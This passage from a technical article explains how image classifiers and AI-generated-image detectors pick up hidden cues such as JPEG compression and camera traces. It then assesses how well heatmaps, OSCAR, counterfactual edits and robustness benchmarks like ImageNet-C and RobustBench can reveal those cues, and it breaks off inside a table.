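Resizing, camera maker and aperture also became easier to detect from the networks, although the team had manipulated only JPEG. This suggests that the networks had learned to retain faint pixel patterns in general, and measurements inside them support this. All the networks carried plenty of JPEG information after the early layers, but one trained on the original ImageNet discarded some of it in the deeper layers, while one trained with a strong correlation kept accumulating it.

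This is good causal evidence because only the correlation changed, while the pictures' subjects and the training procedure stayed the same. The team found the same pattern with two vision transformers, and when they changed picture size instead of compression.

For camera settings, which nobody can reassign after the picture is taken, they selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures from LAION, a large web collection. They measured the association between caption topics and camera settings by Cramér's V:

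V = √( χ² / (*n* · (*k* − 1)) ).

Here χ² measures how far the counts depart from what unrelated labels would give, *n* is the number of pictures and *k* is the number of categories in whichever label has fewer. V ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible. An ordinary random sample had a V of 0.255. The team made a sample with a V of 0.396 by keeping only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and ISO speed, and one with a V of 0.166 by evening out the topics within each combination.

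CLIP-style networks trained on the 0.396 set consistently showed more distraction than those trained on the ordinary sample, and networks trained on the 0.166 set usually showed less. The 0.166 set, which had the weaker association, also gave the best recognition. Metadata prediction followed no clear pattern. This experiment is less conclusive than the JPEG one because choosing different pictures also changes the subject matter, although the overall mix of topics stayed broadly similar.

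### How large is the natural effect?

For JPEG settings and classes, V is only 0.047 in the usual ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000. Since V roughly equals *p* in the JPEG experiment, the natural association in the smaller set is about as strong as if one picture in twenty had its class's setting and the rest had random ones. Part of the association may be chance, because a rough calculation suggests that V without a correction for sample size would be about 0.03 for the smaller set and 0.04 for the larger one even if class and compression were unrelated.

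Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k showed more distraction than those pretrained on the smaller dataset, as the hypothesis predicts. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

A standard ResNet-50 recognised 78.2% of ordinary ImageNet test pictures. Its semantic distraction, the accuracy gap between deliberately opposed arrangements, was 2.7 percentage points for JPEG, 4.2 for resizing and 3.5 for camera type. The average loss in everyday use is probably much smaller, so metadata traces seem to have little influence on ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

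However, the average can be low even if a few classes are closely tied to one compression setting. With 22 equally common settings, V would also be about 0.047 if only two of the 1,000 classes each always had a single setting and the other 998 had no link to any setting. A classifier could then depend heavily on compression for those two classes. The risk is also greater for vision-language encoders, which are more sensitive, and for small collections that draw each class from a different source. The LAION figure of 0.255 is for combinations of camera settings rather than JPEG settings, so it does not show that the problem is five times worse there.

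Networks may retain traces for reasons other than correlation with image content. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG setting. The network was still about as sensitive to traces as one trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator had copied traces from its training data, along with their links to content. But networks may also keep some fine detail unless discarding it improves their performance in training.

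### Two remedies

Stojnić and colleagues' standard training already altered pictures at random, and they tried adding random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale. Blurring alone reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces, while the combination reduced both.

Their other remedy adds a linear layer to an encoder that has already been trained. The layer transforms the encoder's output, and a classifier predicts the JPEG setting from the result. Training alternates between the two. The classifier learns to identify the setting, then the layer learns to make the classifier as uncertain as possible while staying close to the encoder's original output. The layer also learns to move pictures that share a setting further apart in its output. Developers can create the JPEG labels by recompressing pictures themselves.

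The table shows the effect on ResNet-50. Distraction is in percentage points and the other figures are in per cent.

| Remedy | JPEG setting identified | Pictures recognised | JPEG distraction | Resizing distraction | Camera distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Extra picture changes | 30.7 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
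| Both | 24.7 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Using both remedies removed most of the distraction caused by processing but lowered recognition by 1.7 points. The added layer also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera type, although its training used only JPEG labels.

The extra picture changes raised accuracy on three harder test sets: from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich's corrupted pictures), from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions), and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch (drawings). Training on greyscale and recoloured pictures probably helps with drawings anyway, so these gains are not clean evidence that metadata traces had been lowering the network's accuracy. JPEG distraction fell by almost half while accuracy on corrupted pictures rose by only 0.8 points, so a corruption score would hardly have revealed the change.

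The added layer gives somewhat better evidence, because it involves no training on altered colours. It improved accuracy on these test sets for many encoders, with the largest gains for the most sensitive ones, but it sometimes harmed DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder that was not very sensitive to begin with.

### When faint traces are the point

A program that detects AI-generated pictures needs detail that an object classifier should ignore. No lens or sensor produced these pictures, and the generator leaves faint patterns of its own. Stojnić and colleagues therefore expected encoders that retain metadata traces to make better detectors. They labelled each picture as real or generated according to its nearest neighbour. The encoder trained on the original ImageNet averaged 57.3%, a little better than guessing, but the encoders trained with strong JPEG correlations did better.

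Some researchers suggest that CLIP is good at detecting generated pictures because it picks up traces of the camera and file format, but this is probably only part of the reason. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, found that their CLIP-based detector gave higher "generated" scores to pictures with clean framing and high clarity, and lower scores to pictures with a documentary look. They also trained a detector on only 168 such photographic qualities, as scored by CLIP. It scored 0.834 at ranking generated pictures above real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.921 for the full detector. Earlier work that they review found that CLIP-based detectors were stable under compression and resizing, which would be surprising if the detectors relied mainly on file traces.

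A detector that is sensitive to faint detail can also learn the wrong difference between real and generated pictures. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six collections used to train detectors. The generated pictures were all PNG files, which lose no detail, while most or all of the real ones had been compressed as JPEGs. A detector could do well on such a collection by recognising JPEG compression.

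To test this, Grommelt and colleagues trained detectors on GenImage, one of the six collections, and compressed its generated pictures. The detectors then mistook many of them for real photographs. Compression might have erased the generator's patterns, so the team also compressed real photographs of faces, which had been stored as PNG files and contained no such patterns. One detector judged 80.45% of these photographs to be real before compression, 94.84% at JPEG quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. The detector must therefore have taken compression as evidence that a picture was real.

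Picture size was another shortcut. Most of the real photographs that a detector trained on 128 × 128 pixel generated pictures mistook for generated ones were very small. Detectors trained on pictures with matching compression and similar sizes averaged 82.7% accuracy across generators, up from 71.7%, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000.

### A biased detector can look robust

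*BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) measures this problem by how compression changes a detector's score, which runs from 0 for "real" to 1 for "generated". If compression only hides the evidence, scores for real pictures should rise towards 0.5 and scores for generated ones should fall towards it, so the two average shifts roughly cancel. If the detector uses compression as a cue, both shifts go in the same direction. The final measure is the absolute value of the sum of the two shifts at each compression level, averaged over the levels, and it ranges from 0 to 2.

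Researchers trained three CLIP-based detectors on matching real and generated pictures. The detector trained with random compression of both real and generated pictures scored 0.053. The one trained on compressed real pictures and uncompressed generated ones scored 1.059, and the one trained on the reverse scored 0.876. A normal robustness test, which compresses all the test pictures equally, gave very similar results for the last two detectors, although compression pushed their answers in opposite directions.

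Among six published detectors, the scores ranged from 0.075 for B-Free, whose developers had tried to remove such biases, to 1.074 for AIDE. On one of two test collections, AIDE's accuracy improved on average under compression, so a test of accuracy alone would have rated it robust. The measure is imperfect because a detector that merely becomes uncertain can also receive a moderate score, since the shifts in its outputs cancel only if real and generated pictures start about equally far from 0.5. That can't explain AIDE's result, because compression moved its outputs for both kinds of picture strongly towards "real".

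Real and generated pictures may still differ even when their content and format match. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, studied real photographs and nearly identical copies made with part of an image generator. The copies contained more fine detail than the originals, probably because JPEG compression had removed some from the originals. One detector caught 93% of the copies, but far fewer once the team removed a little of their finest detail.

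Chen and colleagues then replaced the finest detail in such copies with that of the original photographs and blended in some of the original pixels. On the resulting test set, several earlier detectors caught fewer than 4% of the copies while still recognising over 96% of the real photographs. A detector trained on copies made this way caught 94.3%. The test favours this detector because it was trained on the same kind of copy, but the detector also outperformed the earlier ones on several collections of pictures from the web.

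Even carefully built collections can contain a hidden format difference. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), which introduced B-Free, used the Synthbuster collection because its files were uncompressed, so no detector could succeed by recognising JPEG. Ricker and colleagues later left out the images from one of Synthbuster's generators because the PNG files turned out to contain JPEG-compressed pictures.

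*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that compression appeared to improve one detector because the real pictures were already JPEGs and the generated ones were not. In a collection examined by *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), the real and generated files used different JPEG tables, so a program could tell them apart using only the file header. The detectors in that study did much worse on screenshots, which had all been rescaled and recompressed. The drop may have occurred because the pictures were unfamiliar, or because the screenshots no longer contained the compression cue.

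## How can a cue that people cannot point to be found?

Researchers already suspected that detectors of AI-generated pictures rely on JPEG compression, so they could show it by recompressing the files. A cue that nobody suspects is harder to find. Researchers usually start with an attribution map, the kind of heatmap that led to the tag on the horse photographs.

### How a heatmap works

Let f(x) be a classifier's score for one class on picture x. Common maps measure different things:

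- A gradient map gives pixel *i* the value |∂f/∂x_i|, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. One backward pass through the network gives this value for every pixel.
- A masking map covers one region R at a time and records how far the score drops, f(x) − f(x with R covered).
- A class activation map adds up the grids of filter responses from one of the network's last layers, with more weight for filters that count towards the class. In a standard ResNet-50, the last grid has 7 × 7 cells, each of which stands for a square of 32 × 32 pixels.

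These maps suit a compact cue, such as a tag, better than a faint one spread across the image. Suppose a tag covers 100 pixels and each adds 0.01 to the score, while a faint pattern covers 10,000 pixels and each adds 0.0001. Both cues add 1 in total, but on a map of each pixel's contribution, the tag's pixels are 100 times brighter than the pattern's. On a map made by covering one patch at a time, covering the tag lowers the score by 1 and covering 100 pixels of the pattern lowers it by 0.01, so someone looking at either map would notice only the tag.

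A heatmap is also of little help when the cue lies on the object itself. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) shows heatmaps for two photographs of the Laysan albatross, a seabird. A classifier named one correctly and called the other a frigatebird, but both heatmaps highlight the bird. They do not show whether the classifier used the beak, the wing or some fine pattern in the feathers.

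### Maps that highlight an unused tag

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested heatmaps by planting known cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of a single class. A model counted as relying on the cue if adding it to pictures from other classes made the model switch its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. A normal model switched less than 10% of the time.

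The team then scored how closely each map matched an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. Scores of 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity, and scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity. For models that relied on the tag in hand X-rays, maps from four gradient-based methods scored 0.65 to 0.81. But maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same kind of picture. On dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on it (0.71).

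None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there. Adebayo and colleagues call the blur "non-visible", but anyone who looks for it can see it, so it was probably easier to find than a camera trace would be. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested why maps highlight unused cues. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the first set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each set.

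The networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. They scored 92.3 at ranking dogs above cats (50 is chance and 100 is perfect) on test pictures with the same correlation, but 79.0 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the second set scored about 89 on both tests.

Heatmaps that reflected what a network had learned would have highlighted the watermark mainly for the first group. The team divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average for the whole picture. With all five attribution methods, this ratio was around 2 when the test picture had a watermark and around 1 when it did not, whichever set the network had trained on. Among networks trained on the first two sets, the watermark's presence in the test picture explained 61% to 70% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training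 explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge filter, which uses no classifier, also highlighted the watermark.

Brightness seems to be much of the reason. When the researchers reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, the pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but three of the five methods tended to give the watermark less importance. One of them, integrated gradients, multiplies each pixel's difference from a reference picture by an average gradient. If the reference is all zeros, pixels with high values tend to get high scores just because their values are high.

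The result is slightly weaker than it looks, because Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which discards whether a pixel counted for or against a class, and tested one type of network with default settings. The watermark may also have had some real effect on networks trained without watermarks, whose score fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half the test pictures had them. Even so, a bright patch on a heatmap is poor evidence of a shortcut. The evidence for the horse tag does not depend on the heatmap, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also cut the tag out and pasted it onto other pictures.

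### Two animals, one set of pixels

Drawings that can be seen as either of two animals are the most extreme case of the overlap problem. In the duck-rabbit drawing, the same lines form the duck's beak and the rabbit's ears, so a map of the important pixels could be identical for both answers.

In *Do you see what I see?*, Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of over 200 such pictures, each with one animal hidden in the body of another. They generated the pictures with ChatGPT, using about 150 prompts for each usable one, and labelled both animals, their eyes and the direction of their gaze. The maps often failed to separate the animals. For a picture of a rabbit and a bear, the map for "bear" marked the rabbit's head, and the maps for both answers marked the bear's face. A method that explains decisions by showing typical image parts confused cheetah fur with eagle feathers.

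The team then fine-tuned networks on the pictures with the eye circled or an arrow showing the direction of its gaze. Both raised accuracy by over 20%, and marks in random places did not help as much. This suggests that eyes and gaze are useful for telling the animals apart, but it doesn't show that an ordinary classifier uses them, because the circles and arrows were new features that the networks could learn from.

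RC Trust (2026), the research centre where Newen did the work, writes that pixel-based explanations do not help people understand why a model chose a particular animal. The claim is plausible, but Newen and colleagues relied on their own judgement of the maps and report no experiment in which other people tried to use them.

### Can people use the maps to find a shortcut?

Adebayo and colleagues ran such an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, usually with an explanation. They rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on spurious signals but did not warn the other.

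One explanation was a gradient map (SmoothGrad). Another listed the training pictures that most influenced the prediction. A third, TCAV, measured how strongly the model responded to concepts chosen in advance, such as stripes. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
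| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Gradient map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chosen concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

People clearly rejected the model that used a shortcut only when they had been warned and were shown TCAV's explanation. However, TCAV can only test a concept that somebody has already thought of. The gradient map made people somewhat less confident in the shortcut model, but their median rating was 3, meaning they were undecided.

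*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a different test, in which people learned from five example pictures and then predicted a classifier's answers to seven new ones. One task, with pictures of wolves, was about detecting bias, and another was a classification problem that is hard for untrained people. Uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's answers, so a misleading heatmap may be worse than no heatmap.

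Both experiments measured something easier than locating a hidden cue, because a participant could distrust a model or predict its answers without knowing which pixels were responsible. A direct test would be to plant a known faint pattern in the images, ask people to mark or describe whatever decided the model's answer, and score their replies against the pattern.

### Comparing maps across models

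If a single heatmap mixes what the model uses with what stands out in the picture, comparing several models on the same pictures may separate the two. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduced OSCAR in December 2025, a method that compares three models. The test model is the one suspected of using a shortcut. The attribute model predicts the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. The balanced model does the same task as the test model, but its training data break the link between attribute and label as far as possible.

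The method then works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for each model on every test picture.
2. Divide the picture into regions, such as the squares of a grid or the areas of a brain atlas, and average the heatmap within each.
3. Rank the regions of each picture from most to least important.
4. Take each region's median rank across all the pictures, which gives one ranking per model.
5. Measure how far the test model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's, beyond what the balanced model's ranking explains.

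The last step uses a partial correlation. If *r* is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and T, A and B stand for the test, attribute and balanced models, then

partial correlation = (r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)).

Suppose r_TA is 0.7 and the other two correlations are both 0.5. The result is (0.7 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.6, so the balanced model leaves much of the agreement between the test and attribute models unexplained. If r_TA were 0.25, the result would be zero, because the balanced model would explain all the agreement.

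The researchers tried OSCAR on detecting blond hair in celebrity photographs (CelebA), fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays (CheXpert), and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans (ADNI). They deliberately linked each label to sex. For the chest X-rays, the test model's 10,000 training pictures included only 25 men with fluid and 25 women without it. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for hair, 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays, and 0.89 for brain scans.

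These values fell when the researchers added more exceptions to the training data. They moved towards zero for chest X-rays and became negative for hair, which the researchers take as a sign that the cues for sex are local in faces and spread out in X-rays. This matches the maps, which highlighted the lower part of the face in CelebA but no single area in CheXpert.

OSCAR also measures something other than whether a network holds information about sex. For CelebA, a simple classifier could predict sex almost perfectly from the test model's internal numbers, scoring 0.98 where 0.5 is chance. The score for the balanced model was 0.97, although that model did much better on its worst group.

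A correlation between rankings doesn't prove that the highlighted regions affect the answer. To test this, the team reduced the weight inside the network of regions that looked tied to sex and increased the weight of regions that looked tied to the task. They compared the results with those from shuffled maps, which put the same weights in the wrong places. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

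| Task and network | No change | OSCAR's map | Shuffled maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair, ResNet-50 | 20.8 | 74.8 | 21.1 |
| Hair, InceptionV3 | 17.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 21.2 |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 26.1 |

For hair, this is good evidence that the map found regions that matter. For chest X-rays, the effect was small or absent. The researchers suggest this is because fluid does not appear in a fixed place. Turning regions up or down may also have little effect when the cue covers most of the picture.

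OSCAR can find regions whose cue people cannot see, but someone must first name the attribute and label the pictures with it. The pictures must also line up, so that a given square always shows roughly the same part of the body or face. The result also depends on the quality of the heatmaps. Comparing models on the same pictures should cancel some of the salience effect that Clark and colleagues found, because a bright watermark stands out in all three maps. But what remains may be small, like the 2% to 3% in their experiment.

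### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A median over all pictures can hide a shortcut that appears in only some of them. If half the pictures have a tag in the left corner and half in the right, neither corner may rank very high overall.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore extended OSCAR to individual pictures and computed two maps for each. The shortcut map shows where the test model agrees with the attribute model after accounting for the balanced model. The task map shows where the test model agrees with the balanced model after accounting for the attribute model. A statistical method then describes each pair of maps as a mixture of eight recurring patterns, which the team calls shortcut groups.

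They applied this to CelebA, CheXpert, Waterbirds, tissue slides from several hospitals (Camelyon17) and skin photographs from two collections (ISIC2019). Some groups consisted mostly of misclassified pictures. In one CelebA group, a vision transformer misclassified nine of the ten most typical pictures, of which nine showed men and eight showed blond people. They chose to show this group because of its high error rate. In a fairer test, they learned the groups and their error rates on half the test pictures and used them to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained well over 20% of the errors in most cases, so an auditor can at least use the groups to decide which pictures to inspect first.

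The maps were less successful at isolating shortcuts. The researchers divided each picture into 256 squares and covered the 32 with either the highest shortcut values or the highest task values. For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, covering task squares cut accuracy by 26.5 points, while covering random squares cut it by 8.7. Covering shortcut squares raised accuracy by 1.3 points but slightly widened the gap between the best and worst groups, which should have narrowed if a shortcut had been removed. On the tissue slides, covering shortcut squares widened the gap by 9.7 points, more than covering random squares did.

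Changing the network's internal responses worked better. Weakening its responses to shortcut regions and strengthening those to task regions narrowed the gap by 9.7 points for a vision transformer on Waterbirds and by 12.8 on chest X-rays. The shuffled control only weakened responses, so it is not a fair comparison for the combined change. The gains on tissue slides were around 3 points. Achara and colleagues note that a hospital's staining, scanner and colour settings may affect the whole picture, which makes such cues hard to remove by region.

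They also warn against reading the shortcut map as showing what causes the decision. A region scores highly if the test and attribute models both rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower, so a bright square can be one that both models largely ignore.

### Asking for a different picture

A counterfactual image approaches the problem from the other side, by asking for the smallest edit that would change the classifier's answer. If a classifier says "cat", the method looks for a similar picture that it would call "dog". Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, give the standard objective, which they credit to Wachter and colleagues:

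min over x′ of r(x, x′) + λ · ℓ(f(x′), y′).

Here r is the distance between the original picture x and the edited picture x′, ℓ is the loss for the desired label y′, and λ sets the balance between r and ℓ.

This is the same optimisation that produces adversarial perturbations, and without further limits it usually finds noise. Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and its score has to rise by 20 to change the answer. Shifting every input by 0.002 in the right direction, about half a brightness step on the 0–255 scale, is enough. The length of this change is √10,000 · 0.002 = 0.2. Redrawing an ear that covers only 100 inputs would require shifting each by 0.2, and the length would be √100 · 0.2 = 2. A search for the shortest change therefore finds the invisible noise rather than the ear.

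Newer methods limit the search to realistic pictures. Many use a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, or code, into a picture, and search among the codes instead of the pixels. But a powerful generator can still produce tiny changes that fool the classifier and mean nothing to people. Zaher and colleagues add a distance based on an adversarially trained network, which they expect to match human perception better than pixel differences do. Their method has three stages:

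1. Encode the original picture and a real picture of the desired class, and place a chain of intermediate codes between them.
2. Adjust the chain so that the pictures along it change gradually. The cost adds up ‖h_k(x_{i+1}) − h_k(x_i)‖² over neighbouring pictures and several layers k of the robust network, where h_k is a layer's response.
3. Let the end of the chain move towards the original as far as it can while the classifier still gives the desired label.

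On animal faces, this changed the classifier's answer 95% of the time, compared with 92% to 98% for four earlier methods. The results were much closer to the originals by a robust measure of distance (0.31, compared with 1.75 to 2.90). That measure somewhat favours the new method, because it came from a different network of the same general kind as the one the method uses. In the team's examples, the earlier methods often distorted the animal or left it looking the same, while the new one recognisably changed its species.

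Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object to relying on a robust helper network while generating the edit. An earlier method used the helper's gradient whenever it differed too much from the gradient of the classifier under study, so the edit might reflect what the helper had learned. Their method uses only the classifier's gradient, but allows changes only where a class activation map, a type of heatmap, is bright. It would therefore miss any cue that the heatmap misses, such as one in the background when the map highlights only the animal.

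Zhang and colleagues use a method that doesn't need a generator. They take a photo of a bird that the classifier got wrong, find the part of the classifier's last feature grid that contributes most to the error, and replace it with a similar part from one of 20 correctly classified pictures. They repeat this until the classifier gets the right answer, up to 100 times. The swapped parts come from real photographs, so they can carry hidden patterns along with visible ones. But the result highlights a region such as the head, and a viewer would probably attribute the change to the head's shape.

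### Would the filter remove the hidden cue?

These limits make counterfactual images readable by excluding changes that a search for hidden cues should keep. Zaher and colleagues adopt the idea of a "semantic divide", which treats a change as an explanation if it affects features people understand and as adversarial otherwise. By that standard, a hidden cue can never appear in a valid explanation. If a classifier relied on a faint sensor pattern, an edit to that pattern alone would count as a failure of the method.

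It is less clear which part of their method filters out brittle changes. The generator and the starting picture of a real dog or cat probably do much of the filtering. The researchers say that the robust distance penalises brittle changes, but a network trained to resist faint noise should barely react to it, so that distance alone would penalise the noise very little. Whichever part does the filtering, the search tends to end at a visible change.

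A counterfactual edit can be correct and still mislead. If a classifier uses both ear shape and compression to tell dogs from cats, an edit that changes the ears may flip its answer. A viewer will rightly conclude that ears matter but learn nothing about compression. The generator may also have copied compression traces from its training pictures, as Stojnić and colleagues suspected of Stable Diffusion. The edit would then change the ears and the traces together, and the viewer would attribute the whole effect to the ears. One check is to pass the original picture through the generator without any edit and see whether the classifier's score changes.

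The unrestricted search keeps hidden patterns, but its results mix real regularities with flaws specific to one network. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues can help separate the two, but it does not identify the pattern.

### What each method can establish

The methods differ in whether they can show that a model holds information about a cue, locate the cue, or show that the cue changes the model's answer. They also differ in how much a researcher must know beforehand.

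| Method | Presence | Location | Causal effect | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers | Yes | No | No | Labels for the suspected cue |
| Heatmap of one model | No, since it may highlight unused features | Roughly, for compact cues | Weak evidence, and only from masking | Nothing |
| OSCAR and shortcut groups | Evidence of reliance, not proof | Regions, but not the pattern within them | Only if changing those regions also changes the results | Labels for the attribute, balanced data, aligned pictures |
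| Counterfactual limited to realistic edits | For visible cues | For visible cues | Yes, for the edit as a whole | A desired label and a generator or real pictures |
| Unrestricted search for a small change | Shows sensitivity to faint patterns | Usually spread over the picture | Yes, for that change, but not for ordinary decisions | A desired label |
| Changing a suspected cue, such as a tag or JPEG setting | Yes, if the answer changes | Only as precisely as the researcher can change it | Yes | A good guess |

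The hard part of finding a hidden cue is guessing what it might be. An auditor can draw candidates from records of the hospital, scanner, camera or file format, even when nobody can see a difference in the images. The auditor can then test whether each candidate can be predicted from the model's internal representations, use OSCAR where the images are aligned, and finally test the effect of changing the candidate without changing the object.

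## What do pixel-robustness tests measure, and what do they miss?

To test for a hidden cue by changing it, an auditor must first guess what the cue might be. Standard robustness tests don't require this guess because they alter every picture in ways fixed beforehand. The two dominant benchmarks are ImageNet-C, which tests corruptions such as noise and blur, and RobustBench, which tests worst-case changes.

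### Average damage

ImageNet-C applies its 15 corruptions at five strengths to ImageNet pictures, which gives 75 damaged versions of each. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these versions, so that the score reflects unfamiliar damage. For a corruption c, they define the corruption error as

CE_c = (E_1,c + … + E_5,c) / (A_1,c + … + A_5,c),

where E_s,c is the classifier's error rate at strength s and A_s,c is the error rate of AlexNet, an early deep network. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), usually given in per cent. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

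In 2019, a ResNet-50 scored 76.7, meaning it averaged 76.7% as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted pictures. On clean pictures it made only 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%), so corruption removed much of its advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative score, which first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures. By that measure, networks had barely become more robust between AlexNet and ResNet.

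Scores have improved a great deal since then. The self-supervised encoder DINOv2 ranks first on the public list *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, with an mCE of 28.2 from April 2023. This third-party list may lack newer results, so the current record could well be lower.

### The worst change within a budget

RobustBench measures robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier f still gets right under every change the budget allows:

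robust accuracy = share of pictures (x, y) with f(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Nobody can check every possible δ for a large network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, three of which use the network's gradients and one only its outputs. Each attack tries the pictures on which the earlier ones failed, and a picture counts as robust if all four fail. The measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, since a better attack might still succeed. *RobustBench* allows ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

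The leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, from 2024, classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. A network with ordinary training classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.0%. MeanSparse, which adds a processing step to an adversarially trained network, reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack tailored to that step cut its score to 73.10%.

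*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a 2024 MeanSparse network as the leader on ImageNet, with 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% accuracy on unaltered pictures. A tailored attack might lower the robust score slightly as well. Bunzel also found that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so stronger ones may exist elsewhere.

Bunzel found that the 30 robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same architecture.

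### Stable, but because of what?

Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient". It limits how a classifier can behave near each test image, but many different rules can meet that limit.

A classifier that uses only the horse tag could score the same 95% on clean, corrupted and attacked pictures, as long as no alteration can hide a tag or create a false one.

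Backgrounds lie even further outside the budget. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 · 224 · 3 = 150,528 values, which here run from 0 to 1. The largest change that the ImageNet budget allows moves every value by 4/255, and its length is

√150,528 · 4/255 ≈ 388 · 0.0157 ≈ 6.1.

A new background might change half the values by 0.3. The length of that change is

√75,264 · 0.3 ≈ 82.

This is more than 13 times as long, and each changed value moves about 19 times as far as the budget allows. A classifier could pass every test within the budget and still change its prediction when the water behind a bird becomes grass.

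The ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each value separately, so it can rule out a change whose length is small. For example, erasing a very small tag might mean changing 100 values by 0.5 each. The length of that change is only √100 · 0.5 = 5, but each value changes by more than the cap allows.

Corruptions can be far larger than this budget, but corruption tests still miss shortcuts because they alter images without regard to the label. When ImageNet-C adds fog or noise to a photo of a waterbird, the bird usually still has water behind it. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the test cannot expose the kind of link between compression and label that misled encoders in Ramos and colleagues' study.

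*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a robustness test that does not depend on a particular attack. It measures whether the pixels that most affect a model's output lie along the edges in the picture. The method marks the strongest edges in the picture and in a map of the model's gradients, then scores how well the two sets overlap. Without any reference results, it ranked pairs of models in the same order as attacks did 84% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The method is fast, but it probably can't replace a test for shortcuts, because the tag also has crisp edges and a classifier that relies on the tag might score well.

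### Faint patterns and strong cues

Whether a robustness test can expose a hidden cue depends on how strong the cue is at each pixel. Suppose pictures of one class contain a pattern that raises some pixel values by *a* and lowers the others by *a*, while the other class has the reverse pattern. A linear classifier multiplies each value by 1 or −1 to match the first pattern and averages the results. If the rest of the picture averages to zero after this multiplication, the score is *a* for the first class and −*a* for the second.

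The table shows the score for a 150,528-value picture of the first class. The classifier is right as long as the score is positive.

| Change to the picture | Faint pattern (*a* = 0.01) | Strong pattern (*a* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.1 |
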